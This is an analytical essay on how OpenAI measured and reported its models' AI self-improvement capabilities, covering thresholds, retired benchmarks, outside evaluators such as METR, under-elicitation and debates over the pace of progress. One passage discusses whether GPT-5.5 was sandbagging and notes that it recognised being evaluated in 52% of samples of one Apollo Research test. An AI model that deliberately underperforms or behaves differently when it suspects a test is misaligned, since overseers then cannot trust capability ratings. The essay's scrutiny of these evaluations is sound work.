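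In biology, OpenAI has published numbers even when it was unsure of them. The GPT-6 Astra card includes a new test in which the model predicts how mutations affect the function of a human protein. OpenAI wrote that setting a threshold was difficult, but it chose a preliminary one of 0.60 after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra scored 0.40. For the debugging test in the same card, OpenAI wrote only that Astra was below the threshold.

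*GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a September 2026 review of that card, found that Astra had improved substantially on every self-improvement test, though not spectacularly on any. It criticized the section for leaving unclear how much the gains mattered. "Where would the threshold be where this would require a reaction?" the reviewer asked. The criticism is about the tests that replaced the pull-request test, but it applies even more strongly to the pull-request test itself, because OpenAI at least published the number of bugs in the newer debugging test.

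OpenAI has published cut-offs for individual biology tests, even though its High thresholds in biology and cybersecurity describe real-world effects. It calls the cut-offs "indicative", which makes clear that they don't decide the rating alone. This precedent weakens one answer OpenAI could give, that no single score can establish High because the rating depends on a model's effect on a whole company's research.

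A published threshold would also have made it easier to judge OpenAI's decision to retire Monorepo-Bench. OpenAI dropped it at the same time as OpenAI-Proof Q&A, explaining that Monorepo-Bench was nearly saturated and OpenAI-Proof Q&A contained impossible problems. That explanation is more convincing than the suspicion that OpenAI dropped Monorepo-Bench because rising scores had made it less useful for ruling out High. GPT-5.5 had scored only 1.7% on OpenAI-Proof Q&A, so a company that wanted to make its models look weak would have kept that test.

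### Who checked the ratings

Outside testers could partly make up for missing thresholds, but they were not always involved. METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for self-improvement in November 2025, according to the contents list of OpenAI's card for that model. The self-improvement sections of the GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5 cards include no outside evaluation, but for GPT-5.5's cybersecurity rating, OpenAI reported results from the security company Irregular and the American and British governments' AI testing bodies.

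METR was involved again for GPT-5.6 Sol and concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. This supported OpenAI's view that the model did not reach the Critical threshold, but it did not settle whether the model could do the work of a mid-career research engineer, which is the threshold for High.

OpenAI also shortened the definition of High in its GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 cards. It described the threshold as equivalent to "a performant mid-career research engineer" and left out the framework's comparison with giving such an assistant to every researcher at the company. The shorter version is easier to test, because OpenAI could give its own engineers the same tasks and compare the results. But ruling out the shorter version doesn't necessarily rule out the longer one, because a model that is worse than an engineer at some parts of the job can work for every researcher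 at once, and so could still speed up the company as much as the framework requires.

### Whether OpenAI tested its models well enough

Another explanation for low scores is that the tests failed to bring out what the models could do. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, argued this in December 2024 in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*. The post is about OpenAI's wider set of risk tests, because OpenAI had not yet published any pull-request results.

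Mowshowitz thought o1's scores on many of these tests were too low to believe. In some cases o1 did worse than its predecessor, o1-preview. Part of the reason was that OpenAI had not run all the tests on the version it released. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon confirmed this and said the version used for the risk tests was worse at following instructions. Roon added that the tests were meant to certify that a model isn't dangerous, not to show off what it can do. Mowshowitz sent OpenAI a draft and questions on 11 December but had received no substantive answer two days later.

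Roon's defence doesn't resolve the problem. Mowshowitz pointed out that OpenAI described its results as lower bounds, while showing that a model is safe requires an upper bound. For example, o3 reproduced 44% of the pull requests, but it might have reproduced 90% with a better harness. OpenAI's argument against a High rating works only if its scores are close to the model's true ability.

METR's own tests of o1 supported Mowshowitz's suspicion. METR estimated that about 70% of the failures it observed were probably spurious, including cases in which o1 used its tools incorrectly. If a model has a score of S and 70% of its failures are spurious, fixing every one of them could raise its score to at most

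1 − 0.3 × (1 − S)

A model that scored 10% could then have an ability as high as 73%. The true figure would probably be lower, because some repaired attempts would fail for other reasons.

The pull-request test gave a clear example of what Mowshowitz had described. About seven weeks after the post, OpenAI reported that o3-mini scored 0% and attributed this to the model's trouble with tools. But poor testing can't explain all of the low scores. If it had been the main problem, scores should have risen much more once models could use the tools properly. o3 could use them and was a stronger model than o1, yet it reached only 44%.

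Mowshowitz thought o1 might deserve a Medium rating in more areas, but he would have been surprised if it were High. He worried more that OpenAI would make the same mistakes with a later model that really was High. That risk grows as models approach the threshold, because a smaller underestimate can then produce the wrong rating.

### Why GPT-5.5 barely improved

Readers on the forum LessWrong discussed OpenAI's self-improvement scores in April 2026, in a thread called *GPT-5.5 released*. One commenter was puzzled that GPT-5.5 had impressive results on other benchmarks but had hardly improved on these, since OpenAI was trying to build an automated AI researcher. By the commenter's count, GPT-5.5 did better than its predecessor on one of the four tests, worse on another, and about the same on the other two.

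The commenter suggested several possible causes. OpenAI might advertise the benchmarks on which its models do best, and might have an incentive not to raise its self-improvement scores too far. GPT-5.5 might also have been sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. Another commenter suggested that further reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for good answers, might be bringing smaller gains.

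OpenAI has an incentive to hide test results that would lead to a High rating for self-improvement, but it is probably not very strong, since that rating mainly requires tighter security. The company already treated GPT-5.5 as High in biology and cybersecurity, which required it to restrict some of the help the model gives customers. It would be strange to accept those restrictions but hide test results to avoid a security requirement. A High rating for self-improvement could still attract attention from regulators and the public, so some incentive remains.

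Some evidence pointed against sandbagging. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave GPT-5.5 reasons to do badly on certain tests. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.5 was its first model not to sandbag on any of Apollo's tests of this type. But in 52% of the samples from one test where it had a reason to do badly, GPT-5.5 showed signs of recognizing that it was being evaluated, and it might behave differently when it doesn't suspect a test. Sandbagging also fits poorly with the model's clear progress on Kaggle competitions, because the model would have had to hold back on some AI research tests and not on others.

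The flaws that led OpenAI to retire two of the four tests in July 2026 are a simpler explanation for much of the pattern. Even a much better model could have gained little on Monorepo-Bench, and a small drop on OpenAI-Proof Q&A meant little. The flaws don't explain the result on the debugging test, where GPT-5.5 had plenty of room to improve but scored 50.5%, not significantly better than GPT-5.4 Thinking.

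Five months later, Astra scored 78% on the debugging test, so if training had stopped improving models' performance on this kind of work, the plateau was temporary.

### The pace of progress after o3

The pull-request score also barely changed, from 44% for o3 in April 2025 to 45% for GPT-5 in August. Analysts were debating whether GPT-5 showed that AI progress was slowing, but those discussed here relied mainly on METR's time horizons, not on OpenAI's internal tests.

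Ryan Greenblatt of the research organization Redwood Research became more doubtful about very rapid progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt estimated that time horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer term. The shorter doubling time looked like an acceleration but could also have been a single jump when o3 came out, followed by a return to the usual pace. Greenblatt had expected larger gains that year on software tasks that models carry out as agents.

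The pull-request scores follow the pattern Greenblatt described, rising steeply up to o3 and then barely changing. METR's figures for o3 and GPT-5 also fit this account. The 50% horizon grew from 92 minutes for o3 to 135 minutes for GPT-5 in just under four months, or one doubling about every 200 days.

Greenblatt then projected that, if the horizon kept doubling every 170 days, models would take about four years to reach 80% reliability on tasks that take a person a month, the point at which automation might start to speed up AI research substantially. Four years is 8.6 doublings, which would lengthen the horizon almost 400-fold, from just under half an hour to a full working month. Greenblatt wasn't confident about projecting so far ahead and thought growth might speed up considerably toward the end of the period.

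In the comments on Redwood Research's site, one reader suggested that OpenAI might have released a modest model to avoid alarming the public while it developed better ones. Greenblatt replied that his view had changed mostly because of the year's other evidence, and that GPT-5 had only prompted him to write about it. Another reader asked why people treated SWE-bench and METR's tasks as the best measures of progress, since SWE-bench covers only a small part of real software engineering. The pull-request test was closer to the work that Greenblatt cared about, but its scores were even flatter, so it would not have shown faster progress.

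Epoch AI compared GPT-5 with GPT-4 and found no slowdown. GPT-5's time horizon was 25 times as long as GPT-4's, and GPT-4's had been 36 times as long as GPT-3's. Both gains fit the long-term trend. The 25-fold gain between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and GPT-5's in August 2025 works out to one doubling about every 190 days. In *GPT-5s Are Alive*, Mowshowitz similarly argued that GPT-5 was on track according to METR's graph. He did not see a large increase in basic ability, but he considered GPT-5 a big advance over GPT-4 that had arrived in stages. He thought people were disappointed partly because the name had led them to expect more.

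Epoch AI and Greenblatt seemed to disagree partly because they compared progress over different periods. Progress at the usual pace looks impressive over the 29 months since GPT-4 but slight over the four months since o3. A one-point difference on a test with an undisclosed number of tasks couldn't show whether that pace was about to change.

The best pull-request score rose to 53% in November 2025. By May 2026 the longest time horizons had reached about 16 hours, the most that METR's tasks could reliably measure. That is about 2.8 doublings in nine months from GPT-5's 135 minutes, or one roughly every 100 days. The comparison is rough because it switches from an OpenAI model to an Anthropic one, but this doubling time is much shorter than the 170 days in Greenblatt's projection.
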